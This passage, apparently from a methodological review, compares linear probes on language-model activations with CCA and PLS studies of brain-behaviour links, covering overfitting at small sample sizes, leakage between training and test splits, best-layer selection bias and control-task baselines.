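| 50 | 0.02 | 56% | 0.58 | 0.20 |

On new data, the probes would fall to 50% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.5, and the canonical correlation would average zero. Even with ten examples per variable, the textbook minimum, noise gives a canonical correlation of 0.44 in the data used for fitting.

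### Why a probe can work with few examples

Many probes trained on fewer examples than dimensions still do well on held-out data, including those in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. This is consistent with the formulas for noise, which describe only the in-sample score. How well the fitted direction works on new data depends on how strong the signal is.

A simple model shows how much. Suppose that the activations in each class vary equally in all D directions, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two class averages are a distance g apart. Someone fits a difference-of-averages probe to n examples, half from each class. Errors in the two averages add a random component to the fitted direction, so on new data the average scores of the two classes are not g standard deviations apart but only about

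g′ = g² / √(g² + 4D/n)

In 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 examples are plenty for fitting a probe when the signal is strong but almost no help when it is weak. If g is 4, the fitted probe is right 92% of the time, compared with 98% for a probe with the ideal direction. If g is 1, the fitted probe is right only 55% of the time, compared with 69% for the ideal one.

Correlations between brain connections and symptoms are mostly weak, but many properties that researchers probe for, such as the sentiment of a review, are easy to read off a large model's activations. This is probably the main reason probing has not had a collapse like the one in CCA studies. Probes for subtle properties do not have this protection, and a low held-out score from a small sample may only mean that the probe had too little data to find the right direction.

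### What penalties and correlated activations change

Activation dimensions are correlated, and activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Neither fact reduces the number of dimensions that matters for overfitting when the fit has no penalty. Least squares, CCA and an unpenalised logistic probe can all scale up a direction of tiny variance as much as the fit requires, so the formulas apply with the full number of dimensions unless some are exact linear combinations of others. For example, if 4,096-dimensional activations lie entirely within a 500-dimensional subspace, 501 replaces 4,097 in Cover's theorem.

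A penalty changes this, because stretching a low-variance direction takes large weights. When a regression has an L2 penalty of strength λ, its weight along a principal component (one of the uncorrelated directions into which one can split the variation) shrinks by the factor

s / (s + λ)

where s is the variance of the activations along that component. Components with s far above λ are almost unaffected, and those with s far below it hardly take part. The sum of these factors over all components is the effective number of dimensions. Suppose that the variance of the k-th component is proportional to 1/k, and set λ to the variance of the 100th. The 4,096 dimensions then count as about 370.

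The penalty works well when the activations are strongly correlated and the property lies along directions of high variance. If the property lies along directions of low variance, the penalty suppresses it together with the noise, so a penalised probe that fails may have missed information that a larger sample would reveal.

Another remedy is to keep only the first few principal components and fit the weights to those. Principal component analysis uses only one of the two tables, so it can't select for chance correlations with the other, and the number of components is a fair value for p in the formulas. Drysdale and colleagues instead kept the 178 connections most correlated with symptoms. When the selection uses the labels in this way, the number of variables kept is not a fair value for p, because the original number still matters.

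### People per variable in brain research

Helmer and colleagues used simulations to study how large a sample CCA and PLS need. They drew both tables from a joint normal distribution with one built-in correlation of known strength. The variance within each table fell off across its principal components as a power law, as in real brain data. For each correlation strength, they made 25 versions of the distribution with different true weights, drew 100 datasets of each sample size from every version, and compared the CCA and PLS results with the true values.

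For CCA, samples per feature (people divided by the total number of variables in both tables) summarised the problem well, as curves for tables of 2 to 64 variables nearly coincided when the team plotted them against this ratio. For PLS the fit was looser, and dividing the sample size by the number of variables raised to the power of 1.5 worked better. PLS therefore needs more people per variable as the number of variables grows.

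Helmer and colleagues then set a standard of a 90% chance of detecting the association and errors of at most 10% in its strength, the weights, the scores and the loadings. To meet this for a true correlation of 0.3, CCA needed about 50 people per variable, while a typical study had about five.

Bao and colleagues' mathematically derived formula agrees closely with the simulations. With tables of equal width and 50 people per variable, a true correlation of 0.3 appears in-sample as 0.33, an error of 10%. At ten people per variable it appears as 0.45, compared with 0.44 from noise alone. At five, the true correlation is below the detection threshold, and the expected result is 0.60 whether or not the relationship exists.

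Real data followed the same pattern. Helmer and colleagues used 948 people from the Human Connectome Project and 100 components per table, for which the noise formula gives a correlation of 0.61. At the full sample size, the in-sample correlation was still falling and the cross-validated one still rising. For the 20,000 people they used from the UK Biobank, a British health study, the formula gives only 0.14, and the in-sample and cross-validated correlations met at about 0.5. The team considers that value near the upper end of what to expect, because the behavioural table covered an unusually wide range of measures.

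They also collected 100 CCAs from 31 publications that related brain images to behaviour. Most had fewer than ten people per variable. A regression on the number of people per variable alone predicted the reported correlations with an R² of 0.83, although the studies differed in their participants, scanning methods and questionnaires. A reader could have estimated most of the reported correlations without knowing which part of the brain or which behaviour a study examined.

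Most of the 100 associations were compatible with true correlations anywhere from 0 to about 0.5, so the high R² does not mean that all of them were false. With so few people per variable, true correlations across that range would produce nearly the same reported figure. Studies with well over ten people per variable were more informative and appeared compatible only with true correlations of 0.3 or less. Helmer and colleagues note that selective reporting may have added to the inflation, if researchers tried several analyses and published the strongest.

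### Thousands of people or hundreds

Marek and colleagues published *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* in *Nature* in 2022. They made the claim in the title both for correlations between single brain measures and single behaviours and for multivariate methods such as CCA. According to Helmer and colleagues, the paper's held-out canonical correlations averaged 0.17.

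Spisak, Bingel and Wager replied in 2023 that multivariate studies can be replicable with moderate samples. Other critics argued that focused designs and well-chosen groups of participants would show larger effects, or that cross-validation avoids the inflated estimates. Liu and colleagues (2023) agreed with Marek that replicable associations require large-scale data. Helmer and colleagues reached a similar view for analyses with hundreds of variables.

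Much of the disagreement arises because the two camps have in mind studies with true correlations of different strengths, so both can be right. By Bao and colleagues' formula, keeping the in-sample overestimate to 10% takes about 15 people per variable if the true correlation is 0.5, about 50 if it is 0.3 and about 170 if it is 0.17. A study with 40 variables would therefore need between 600 and almost 7,000 people.

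Wang, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Replicability of multivariate brain-behaviour associations depends on clinical profile*, tested the question directly on 40,514 people from the UK Biobank. They used 162 measures of the brain's white matter and 43 measures of cognitive test performance, and reduced each set to 20 principal components. In each of 100 repetitions, they set aside a random half of the people for testing and fitted CCAs to samples of 50 to 20,257 people from the other half. They estimated the components and all other preprocessing parameters on the training sample only.

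With 50 people, the average correlation was 1.00 in the training half and −0.03 in the test half. The noise formula predicts a training correlation of 0.98 for two tables of 20 components. The difference probably comes from the 18 confounding variables, such as sex and blood pressure, that were regressed out of both tables. Each one removes a dimension, which leaves about 31. Two tables of 20 components must overlap in 31 dimensions, so a perfect correlation is guaranteed. For data corrected this way, n in the noise formulas should be the number of people minus the number of confounders.

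The test correlation became distinguishable from zero at 213 people and from shuffled data at 487. It reached 0.33 in the largest samples. Bao and colleagues' threshold for 213 people and 20 components per table is 0.32, so the association began to appear at about the sample size the theory predicts.

The researchers conclude that about 500 people are enough for reproducible correlations and meaningful loadings in data like theirs, a more lenient standard than Helmer and colleagues set. Among people without any diagnosis, the test correlation was 0.15 with 487 people and 0.27 with the largest sample. Closing the gap between training and test correlations took well over 1,000 people. Five hundred people may therefore be enough to show that an association exists, but not to measure it accurately.

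Some evidence supports the critics' argument about focused samples. With 487 people who had a history of psychoactive substance use, the test correlation was 0.24, and the healthy group needed 1,116 people to match it. The advantage was specific to that group, as prediction worked about as well in people with high blood pressure as in the full sample.

Cross-validation did not make small studies reliable. The team also tried averaging 100 CCAs fitted to different parts of the training sample. With 50 people, this removed the inflation but did not detect the association. The average correlation fell to 0.01 in training and −0.01 in testing, and the test correlations varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.20. If many small laboratories ran this analysis and published only encouraging results, the literature would again contain inflated correlations, even though the method itself does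 not inflate them.

A large sample also does not show why two measures are correlated. The researchers deliberately did not remove the effect of age, and they cite earlier work in which removing it reduced the correlations to near zero. Much of the 0.33 correlation may therefore arise because white matter and test performance both change with age.

### How much data probes need

Probing data sets are often large because researchers can usually get more activations by running the model on more text, whereas more brain scans require more volunteers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, found that the data sets in common collections of probing tasks ranged from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000. The grammaticality probes of Wang, Qiu and colleagues are at the upper end, with 50,000 sentences and a damaged copy of each. If a fifth of such data were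 held out, a probe on 4,096-dimensional activations would have about 20 training examples per dimension. The effective number would be lower, because a sentence and its damaged copy are not independent.

The smallest probe datasets have a few hundred examples for several thousand dimensions. That ratio is worse than in any of the depression studies after their selection step, so only the held-out score of a probe trained on such a dataset is worth reading.

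Zhu and colleagues set out to replace habit with a calculation. They used a bound from learning theory, which limits how far a fitted classifier can fall short of the best possible one of its kind:

gap < √(2 log(2F/δ) / n)

Here n is the number of training examples, F is the number of different classifiers the fit could have produced, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. They conclude a probe on 4,096 dimensions needs about 40,000 training examples to come within five percentage points of the best accuracy.

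That figure comes from a miscount of F, the number of possible probes. The paper stores each weight as a 32-bit number, which can take 2³² values, and sets F to 2³² × 4,097. The correct F for 4,097 independent weights is (2³²)⁴⁰⁹⁷, because each value of one weight can be combined with every value of the others. With the correct F, the bound requires about 73 million examples. With the published F, going from 768 to 4,096 dimensions raises the requirement by only about 3%, whereas Cover's theorem and the regression formula both imply that it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

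The corrected figure is of little practical use because the bound has to cover the worst case, and probes work with far fewer than 73 million examples. Zhu and colleagues' experiments, which do not depend on the bound, are a better guide. The team fitted logistic probes to subsets of various sizes and asked how often a significance test would detect a difference between two sets of representations, aiming for a detection rate of at least 80%.

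The number of sentences needed depended mostly on the size of the difference. The team compared BERT, an early language model, with a copy they had damaged by training it on scrambled text. About 1,000 training and 256 test sentences were enough to show a difference in how well a probe could detect whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. Showing a difference between BERT and GloVe, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, took about 16,000 training and 4,096 test sentences when the probe had to identify the tense of a sentence. When the team compared a logistic probe with a small neural network on the swapped-word task, they found no reliable difference even with 65,600 training sentences.

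The number of training examples per dimension determines how good a probe's fitted direction is, but the precision of its held-out score depends on the number of test examples, regardless of how many dimensions the activation has. If a probe is right on 90% of 1,000 independent test examples, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points. With 100 test examples it is about six, which is larger than many of the differences between layers or models that probing papers discuss.

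### CCA between two networks

Machine learning researchers have also used CCA to measure how similar two networks are. They show both networks the same n images and record one layer of each, which gives two tables with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. They then run a CCA on the two tables and average the canonical correlations. CCA suits this task because two networks may hold the same information in different linear combinations of neurons, and CCA ignores such differences.

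Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this strength makes comparisons of wide layers meaningless. If a layer has at least as many neurons as images, and its activations are linearly independent across the images, a weighted sum of its neurons can reproduce any list of numbers, one per image. Two such layers can therefore always match perfectly, even if one comes from a trained network and the other holds random values. The proof covers every similarity measure that ignores invertible linear mixing. Some image networks have layers with more neurons than there are images in their whole training set, so gathering enough data for a valid comparison may be impossible.

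Their alternative, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the networks by measuring whether pairs of images that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other. Linear CKA adds up the squared covariances between all neurons of one layer and all neurons of the other, then divides by a measure of the variation within each layer. Directions with little variance contribute little to this sum, much as in PLS. CKA could match corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starting points, which the CCA measures failed to do reliably.

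When CKA is used to compare a model with a brain, an experimenter can show an animal many images but record only a small fraction of its neurons. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, found that this makes the measured similarity too low, both for CKA and for a version of CCA restricted to the top ten components. The missing neurons distort the main directions of variation in the brain data, so they no longer line up with the model's. As a result, a good model of the brain can look like a poor one. Having too few examples has the opposite effect on CCA, inflating the measured similarity.

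The difference between in-sample and held-out scores also appears in comparisons between networks. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained five networks on correctly labelled images and five on the same images with randomly permuted labels, which the second group could only memorise. On the training images, the final outputs were highly similar within each group because every network had learned its training labels. On test images, the outputs stayed similar only among the networks trained on correct labels.

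## Splitting the data so that the test set is independent

Held-out data can reveal that a probe is overfitted only if they are independent of the data used to fit it. Two statements about the same scientist, or two brain scans taken a few seconds apart, are separate examples, but much of one can be predicted from the other. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a probe can do well on the test example merely because it has fitted the training example.

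### The order of the steps

Before splitting the data, a researcher has to decide which unit the claim generalises over. A claim that a probe detects false statements usually covers statements about any person, place or thing, including those missing from the data set. The unit is then the entity a statement is about, so 1,000 statements about 100 entities count as 100 units. For a claim about new phrasings, the unit is the sentence template. For a probe meant to flag deceptive conversations, the unit is the whole conversation, because messages within a conversation resemble each other.

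The researcher then assigns each unit, with all its examples, at random to the training, validation or test set. A simple check is that the number of units appearing in more than one set is zero.

Datasets often put each entity in every template, so a strict split discards many statements. Suppose that 100 entities each appear in 10 templates. To test new entities in new templates, one might train on 80 entities in 8 templates (640 statements) and test on the other 20 entities in the other 2 templates (40 statements). The remaining 320 statements must be discarded because they share an entity or a template with the training set. Splitting by entity alone keeps all 1,000 statements, but it supports only a claim about new entities in familiar templates.

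After the split, every step that computes something from the data may use only the training part. This includes computing the averages used to standardise activations, finding principal components and choosing which variables to keep. For this reason, the Dutch depression team selected brain connections again in every fold.

The researcher then fits probes at various layers and token positions, with various penalties, compares them on the validation part and picks one. The researcher evaluates only this probe on the test set, and only once. A researcher who gets a disappointing score and tries again with a different layer is using the test set as another validation set.

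In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to predict whether a language model would solve a maths or coding problem, using activations from before the model had written anything. They chose the layer, token position and penalty by five-fold cross-validation within the training problems, and scored the probes on separate test problems.

They also guarded against the possibility that the language model's own training data included the test problems, which a random split cannot prevent. For competition maths, they trained probes on problems from 1983 to 2024 and tested them on problems from 2025. For coding problems, they split by date, based on when each model was released.

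### Nested cross-validation and multiple hold-outs

A three-way split can leave too few examples in each part. Nested cross-validation avoids this by using each unit in the test set in turn. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) used it on brain recordings of people listening to eight stories. They set one story aside for testing. They then fitted a regression with many different penalties to six of the other seven stories and validated it on the remaining one, rotating until each of the seven had been the validation story once. They kept the penalty that predicted best, tested the resulting model on the story they had set aside, and repeated the procedure with each of the eight stories as the test set.

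Every story contributes to the test score, but no story influences the settings used to predict it. This takes 8 × 7 = 56 fits per candidate setting, which is manageable for a linear model. The score describes the whole procedure rather than any single probe, because the selected penalty or layer may differ across the eight rounds.

Brain researchers also use a variant called the multiple hold-out framework. Mihalik, Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Holdouts With Stability*, applied it to 345 adolescents and young adults, with 219,079 brain variables and 364 answers and background facts for each person. They used sparse PLS, which, like sparse CCA, sets many weights to zero. The steps were as follows:

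1. Put a random 80% of the people in an optimisation set and hold out the other 20%.
2. Split the optimisation set 50 times into training and validation parts, and use these splits to choose the penalties.
3. Refit the model on the whole optimisation set and measure the correlation in the held-out people.
4. Run a permutation test on that correlation.
5. Start again from step 1 with a new random split, ten times in all.

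In step 2, the team looked for penalties that gave a high correlation in the validation data and similar weights across splits. The second criterion guards against the kind of instability that the Dutch depression team found by leaving out one patient at a time.

The ten held-out sets are random draws from the same 345 people, so they overlap. Ten good results are much weaker evidence than ten studies of different people, and dividing their standard deviation by √10 would give too small a standard error. The folds of ordinary cross-validation have a milder form of the same problem because they share most of their training data.

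### Twins, entities and pairs

Identical twins have similar brains and habits. If one twin is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a CCA that has overfitted the first will look as if it generalises to the second. In *The functional overlap between respiration and global signal and its behavioral relevance*, a study of 770 people from the Human Connectome Project, Yuan, Luo and Zhang (2025) kept identical twins on the same side of every split. Their stated rule covers only identical twins, although the project also recruited other siblings.

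For probes, the closest equivalent is several questions about the same person. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, measured how much this matters. In their data set, ScientistQA, a language model answers each question by choosing between two scientists, and a detector predicts whether the answer is right. With questions split at random, one detector, a small neural network that reads hidden states (activations), had an AUROC of 0.90 on a Llama model. When all questions about a person were kept on the same side of the split, its AUROC fell to 0.77 according to the paper's table, or 0.73 according to its text.

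Some of the drop may come from a change in procedure, because the team used a single hold-out for the random split and five-fold cross-validation for the grouped one. But their own detector, which removes keywords from the question and measures how the model's preference changes, went through a similar change and fell only from 0.92 to 0.91. The two detectors looked about equally good on the random split, but the team's was much better on new people. The other detector probably did worse because a language model gets questions about some people wrong more often than others. A detector that can recognise the person can use this to predict the label, but only for people in its training data.

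Matched pairs can push a score in either direction. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026), the task was to tell which of two replies to the same request a person had preferred. The first version of the paper reported two probes with strikingly different results:

- One probe read the difference between the activations for the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference and its negative, with opposite labels. A linear probe without a constant that gets one of these rows right must also get the other right, so a test row whose mirror image was in the training set was a free point. Accuracy was 84.5%.
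- The other probe read one reply at a time, and 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training set. Partners share the whole conversation up to the final reply but have opposite labels. A probe that had memorised the conversation gave the test reply its partner's label, which was wrong. Accuracy was 21.75%, far below chance.

Kirin at first took the contrast as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. Kirin then split the data by pair, fixed a fault in the truncation of long texts and used much more data. With these changes, the first probe scored 61.5%. The second probe labelled 54.9% of single replies correctly and ranked the two replies in a pair almost as well as the first probe did, so the results no longer supported the idea of a stored comparison.

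Yen (2026) also found below-chance accuracy in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, using probes fitted to pairs of prompts in which a passage either agreed or disagreed with the correct answer to a question. At layer 8, held-out accuracy was 24% with a random split by row and 56% with a split by pair. Anyone who chose a layer by its row-split accuracy would be comparing how much the leak distorts each layer's score.

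Shared sources are easy to miss when a data set has several levels. *GSM-Symbolic*, a collection of maths problems for testing language models, has templates at three levels of difficulty, all derived from the same 100 questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) describes an analysis that split the templates within each level, so that no template was in both parts. But for most of the roughly 35 questions in the smaller part, the larger part contained a template derived from the same question at a different level. Splitting by original question left the main result unchanged to two decimal places and weakened a secondary one. This split also left only 15 distinct questions in the smaller part instead of about 35, which may explain some of the weakening.

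Overlap does not always inflate a score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports on probes that detect corrupted reasoning steps, using data with many variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models, probably because the same problem occurs in both sound and corrupted versions, so recognising it does not reveal the label. Overlap does the most harm when recognising the unit reveals its label, as with Tong and colleagues' scientists, or suggests the opposite label, as with pairs. Running both splits takes little extra work and shows whether overlap affects the score.

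Splitting by unit also cannot fix a leak that comes from how the examples are built. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026), a probe used the part of a model's solution before the final answer to predict whether the solution to a maths problem would be correct. To keep the answer out of this text, Kirin cut it at the final-answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. But the correct number also determined whether a solution was labelled correct, so the position of the cut depended on the label. A later test avoided this by using the first 48 tokens of each solution's reasoning.

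### Observations that are close in time

The best-documented leak between neighbours comes from studies that predict brain recordings from a language model's activations. Participants read or hear a text, a language model processes the same text, and a regression predicts the recording at each point in the brain. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models in this way. The best, GPT2-XL, explained all the variance in one data set that was not due to measurement noise. They took this as a sign that the brain may also be optimising for next-word prediction.

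Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the three data sets behind this claim. In the main one, people read passages of three or four sentences in a scanner, which took one image per sentence. Nine participants read 384 sentences in one experiment, and six read 243 in the other. Earlier studies had assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random. But the scanner signal changes slowly, so the image for a passage's second sentence resembles those for the first and third regardless of the words.

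To measure this effect, the team built a feature that contains no language. They gave each sentence its own column, with a 1 in that sentence's row and 0 elsewhere, then blurred the columns so that neighbouring sentences in a passage had similar values and sentences from different passages had nothing in common. With shuffled splits, this feature predicted the recordings better than GPT2-XL in both experiments, and it accounted for 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one and 63% in the other. In recordings of people listening to stories, with a brain image taken every two seconds, its R² was more than 100 times that of GPT2-XL.

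The comparison slightly favours the blurred feature, because the team picked the blur width that worked best. Sentences in the same passage are also related in meaning, so some of the variance that the feature and the language model both explain may be related to language. Neither point justifies the shuffled split, because a feature that contains no information about the words should not outperform a language model on a test of language processing.

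The team then made contiguous splits, with each passage or story entirely on one side. For the passages, this reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers. The middle layers now predicted best, whereas the early and late layers had done so with shuffled splits. Across layers, scores from the two kinds of split correlated at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. For the stories, GPT2-XL no longer predicted any of the 60 brain regions significantly better than a constant did. The third data set, recorded from electrodes on the brain, was less affected, and the pattern of scores across layers was broadly similar for the two kinds of split (r = 0.62).

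Training and testing probes on neighbouring tokens carries the same risk. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long strings of letters produced by a random process with hidden states. They fitted probes to recover the belief state, meaning the probability of each hidden state given the letters so far. In their main analysis, they trained the probes on 1,000 random positions out of 5,000 and tested them on the rest, so most test positions lay close to a training position with a similar belief state.

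They checked this by training on the first 1,000 positions and testing on the next 4,000, and separately by testing on a different string. Across 240 combinations of model and process, the median R² was 0.986 with the random split, 0.970 with the contiguous split and 0.976 on new strings. The leak was therefore mostly harmless, but for one process that changes especially slowly, R² fell from 0.88 with the random split to 0.64 with the contiguous split and 0.74 on a new string. The researchers suspect, but have not tested, that 1,000 neighbouring positions cover too few of the possible belief states to train a good probe. If so, part of the drop is not due to leakage.

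### Reporting the best layer or the best fold

Choosing a layer by its test score inflates the result even if the split is perfect. Suppose that the activations contain nothing about the label, and someone fits a probe at each of 32 layers and scores all of them on the same 200 test items. Each accuracy is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 3.5 percentage points

The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score about 57%, and a significance test that didn't correct for the search would give a p-value of about 0.02. Trying five token positions at every layer makes 160 combinations and raises the expected best score to about 59%.

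The expected excess is smaller for real layers, because they are not independent. Each layer adds to a running sum, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and probes fitted to them tend to be right and wrong about the same items. If the accuracies of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the expected excess would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8) ≈ 0.45, and the best layer would score about 53%. Nobody knows this correlation in advance, so it is simpler to choose the layer on validation data. The chosen layer's test score then averages 50%, as it should.

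If there are no data to spare for validation, researchers can instead correct the significance test for the search over layers. Yen searched 21 layers, shuffled the labels 2,000 times, and recorded the highest AUROC over all 21 layers in each shuffle. Comparing the best layer's real AUROC with these maxima accounts for the search and for the similarity between layers, because the shuffled analyses use the same activations. In another of Yen's tests, which compared the probe with random directions, correcting for the number of layers raised layer 18's p-value from 0.046 to 0.93.

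Feghhi and colleagues split their data carefully but still used test data to pick GPT2-XL's best layer. This inflates GPT2-XL's score, but it does not undermine their argument that the model's predictions owe little to language processing, because a higher score makes that argument harder to support.

Picking the best fold is a similar mistake. Yuan and colleagues ran CCAs between behaviour and two kinds of brain map, one showing how closely each region follows the brain-wide average signal and the other how closely it follows breathing. They used ten-fold cross-validation, and the text of the paper first gives the maximum out-of-sample correlations, which were 0.42 and 0.47. The averages over the ten folds were 0.10 and 0.21.

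Each test fold had only about 77 people, so the correlations varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.16. The highest of ten random draws from normal distributions with the same means and standard deviations would be about 0.39 and 0.45. The reported maxima are close to these values, so chance alone could explain how far they exceed the averages. The best folds suggest shared variance of 17% and 22%, compared with 1% and 4% for the average correlations.

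The researchers allowed for the ten folds in their significance test by requiring p < 0.005 in a single fold instead of the usual 0.05. Both averages were also significant, so some association probably exists. But correcting the p-value does not correct the size of the correlation. The in-sample correlations were 0.74, while the formula for pure noise gives 0.70 for two tables of 100 components and about 690 people.

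The researchers also used the best fold to check the weights. Mihalik and colleagues similarly illustrated their main results with the split that had the best combination of correlation and stability, and put the others in a supplement. The first brain pattern involved 22% of the brain variables in that split, compared with an average of 37% over all the splits. A reader of the main figures would therefore think the pattern was more selective than it usually was.

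### How many independent examples there are

Splitting by entity prevents entities that also appear in the training data from inflating the test score, but it does not make the score's margin of error right. For example, a probe might be 90% accurate on a test set of 1,000 statements, ten about each of 100 entities. If all the statements were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or 0.9 percentage points.

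The probe's successes and failures are probably not independent, since an entity that is hard for the probe in one statement is likely to be hard in the next. Let ρ be the correlation between being right on one statement and being right on another about the same entity, and let m be the number of statements per entity. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182. The standard error rises to √(0.9 × 0.1 / 182), or 2.2 points, and the 95% interval widens from roughly 88–92% to 86–94%. Writing more statements about the same entities hardly helps, because the effective sample size can never exceed the number of entities divided by ρ, which is 200 here.

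In practice ρ is unknown, entities have different numbers of statements, and the score may be an AUROC, for which this formula does not hold exactly. A bootstrap by entity handles all three problems. Each bootstrap sample consists of 100 entities drawn at random with replacement from the 100 test entities, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The score for that sample uses every statement about each drawn entity, repeated as many times as the entity was drawn. After a few thousand samples, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores form a 95% confidence interval.

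Two probes can be compared by computing both scores on each resample and taking the interval of the difference. The interval reflects chance variation in which entities landed in the test set. It doesn't include variation from the choice of training set, because the probes are not retrained, and it tends to be too narrow when there are only a few entities.

Resampling by entity rather than by example changes the interval little if most entities occur once. Yen had 67 positive examples from 63 entities, and the interval for the AUROC was 0.866 to 0.939 when resampling by entity and 0.863 to 0.940 when resampling by example.

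The size of the smaller class matters too. In the study that predicted whether a model's answers would be correct, Kirin resampled by question because each question had four answers. On the first 170 questions, adding hidden states to simple features such as answer length raised the AUROC by 0.141 on a set of logic puzzles, but the held-out answers included only about 19 wrong ones, and the interval ran from 0.004 to 0.290. On 510 new questions, the gain was 0.095, with an interval from 0.038 to 0.157.

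Ignoring correlations between errors makes results look more certain than they are, which is mainly a problem for positive claims. Feghhi and colleagues used a t-test that treated the errors on successive sentences as independent, and they acknowledge that this produces too many significant results. They relied on the test only where it found nothing significant.

### When the unit is the model

Running a hundred thousand statements through one network gives data about only that network. This is enough for someone who wants an alarm for a particular deployed model, because the claim is only about that model. But the claim that "language models represent truth linearly" is about models in general, so testing one network gives a sample size of one, however small the margin of error on its probe's accuracy.

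Brain researchers are used to distinguishing the unit they split their data by from the unit they calculate error bars across. Feghhi and colleagues split their data by passage, because they wanted to predict responses to new text, but they calculated their error bars across participants. In one experiment, the recordings came from 92,450 points across nine people's brains.

The same study shows how misleading results from a single network can be. The team also tested ten untrained copies of GPT2-XL, each with different random starting weights. In one experiment, the layer that best predicted the brain recordings was the input layer in six copies, the next layer in three, and layer 19 in one. A researcher who had tested only that last copy might have concluded that the middle of the network was special.

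Testing several models still supports only a modest generalisation. Balcells and colleagues could decode belief states in all six language models they tested. If six models drawn at random from a population all show an effect, the share of the population that has it could still be as low as 61%, because 0.61⁶ is about 0.05. The six models come from three families (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), and models in a family tend to share training data and design. Treating the three families as the units lowers the bound to 37%.

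Fine-tuned versions of one model are even more closely related. Kirin's preference study used one looped model, which runs its layers several times for each token, and two fine-tuned versions of it. Kirin lists this as a limitation. In the study of answer correctness, Kirin found that probes trained on one version worked on the others without retraining. Such versions are like identical twins, so testing a second one adds little evidence about models in general.

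## Choosing what a probe's score must beat

A held-out score can be free of leakage and far above chance and still be poor evidence about what a network has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) fitted linear probes to ELMo, an early language model, to predict the part of speech of each word in newspaper text. The probe chose among 45 tags and was right for 97.2% of held-out words. When they replaced the layers that add context with untrained ones, a probe was still right for 96.3%, so training those layers appeared to add less than one percentage point.

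Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8, which could be high or low depending on the comparison. Some researchers compare a probe with an upper limit, such as human performance or a model trained directly for the task. Lower baselines matter more for validation, because beating each one rules out a different uninteresting explanation of the score.

### Shuffled labels

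The least demanding baseline is a permutation test like the one the Dutch depression team ran. The researcher keeps the activations, shuffles the labels and repeats the whole procedure, including any search over layers. Passing is evidence of some relation between activations and labels beyond chance.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a shuffled-label check for probes that predict correctness in medical question answering. The AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.77 with the real labels and averaged 0.488 over all layers with shuffled ones. But the best layer for each of 16 combinations of model and writing style averaged 0.56 on shuffled labels, and one reached 0.62. Anyone who reports a best layer's score should compare it with these higher figures.

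The paper concludes that the probe is reading "the correctness signal, not spurious structure", but shuffling the labels cannot rule out spurious structure. If correct answers tend to be longer, a probe could score well by detecting length. Its score would still fall to chance on shuffled labels, because shuffling also breaks the link between length and correctness.

One remedy is to build the suspected confounders into the statistic. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes probes for detecting whether a language model has seen a benchmark in training. The statistic is

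T = max over layers of (probe accuracy − accuracy from nuisance features alone)

and the permutation test recomputes all of it, including the maximum, for every shuffle. This is cheap for a least-squares probe. Its held-out predictions are a fixed matrix multiplied by the labels, so one can compute the matrix once per layer and reuse it. A thousand shuffles over 24 layers then take seconds on a laptop. Logistic probes lack this shortcut and need refitting each time.

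The shuffling also has to preserve the structure of the data. If ten statements about a person share a label, they should still share a label after the shuffle. Otherwise the shuffled data contain more independent examples than the real data, and chance scores will look less variable than they are.

### Random labels for each word

A probe can pass the shuffling test by learning a word list. "Dog" is nearly always a noun, so a probe that can tell which word an activation came from can memorise its usual tag, even if the network has learned nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to measure this. They gave each distinct word one random tag, drawn according to how common the tags are, and relabelled the whole text accordingly. "Dog" might become a preposition everywhere. No network could have learned these tags in training, but a probe can memorise them and apply them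 to the same words in held-out text. They then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer reached 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with 1,000 hidden units was hardly better on the real task (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the control task, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting it to ten hidden units raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely reduced accuracy on the real task. Dropout, a popular way to limit overfitting, did not improve selectivity.

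For linear probes, control tasks also shed light on the near-tie with the untrained layers:

| Representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained context layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

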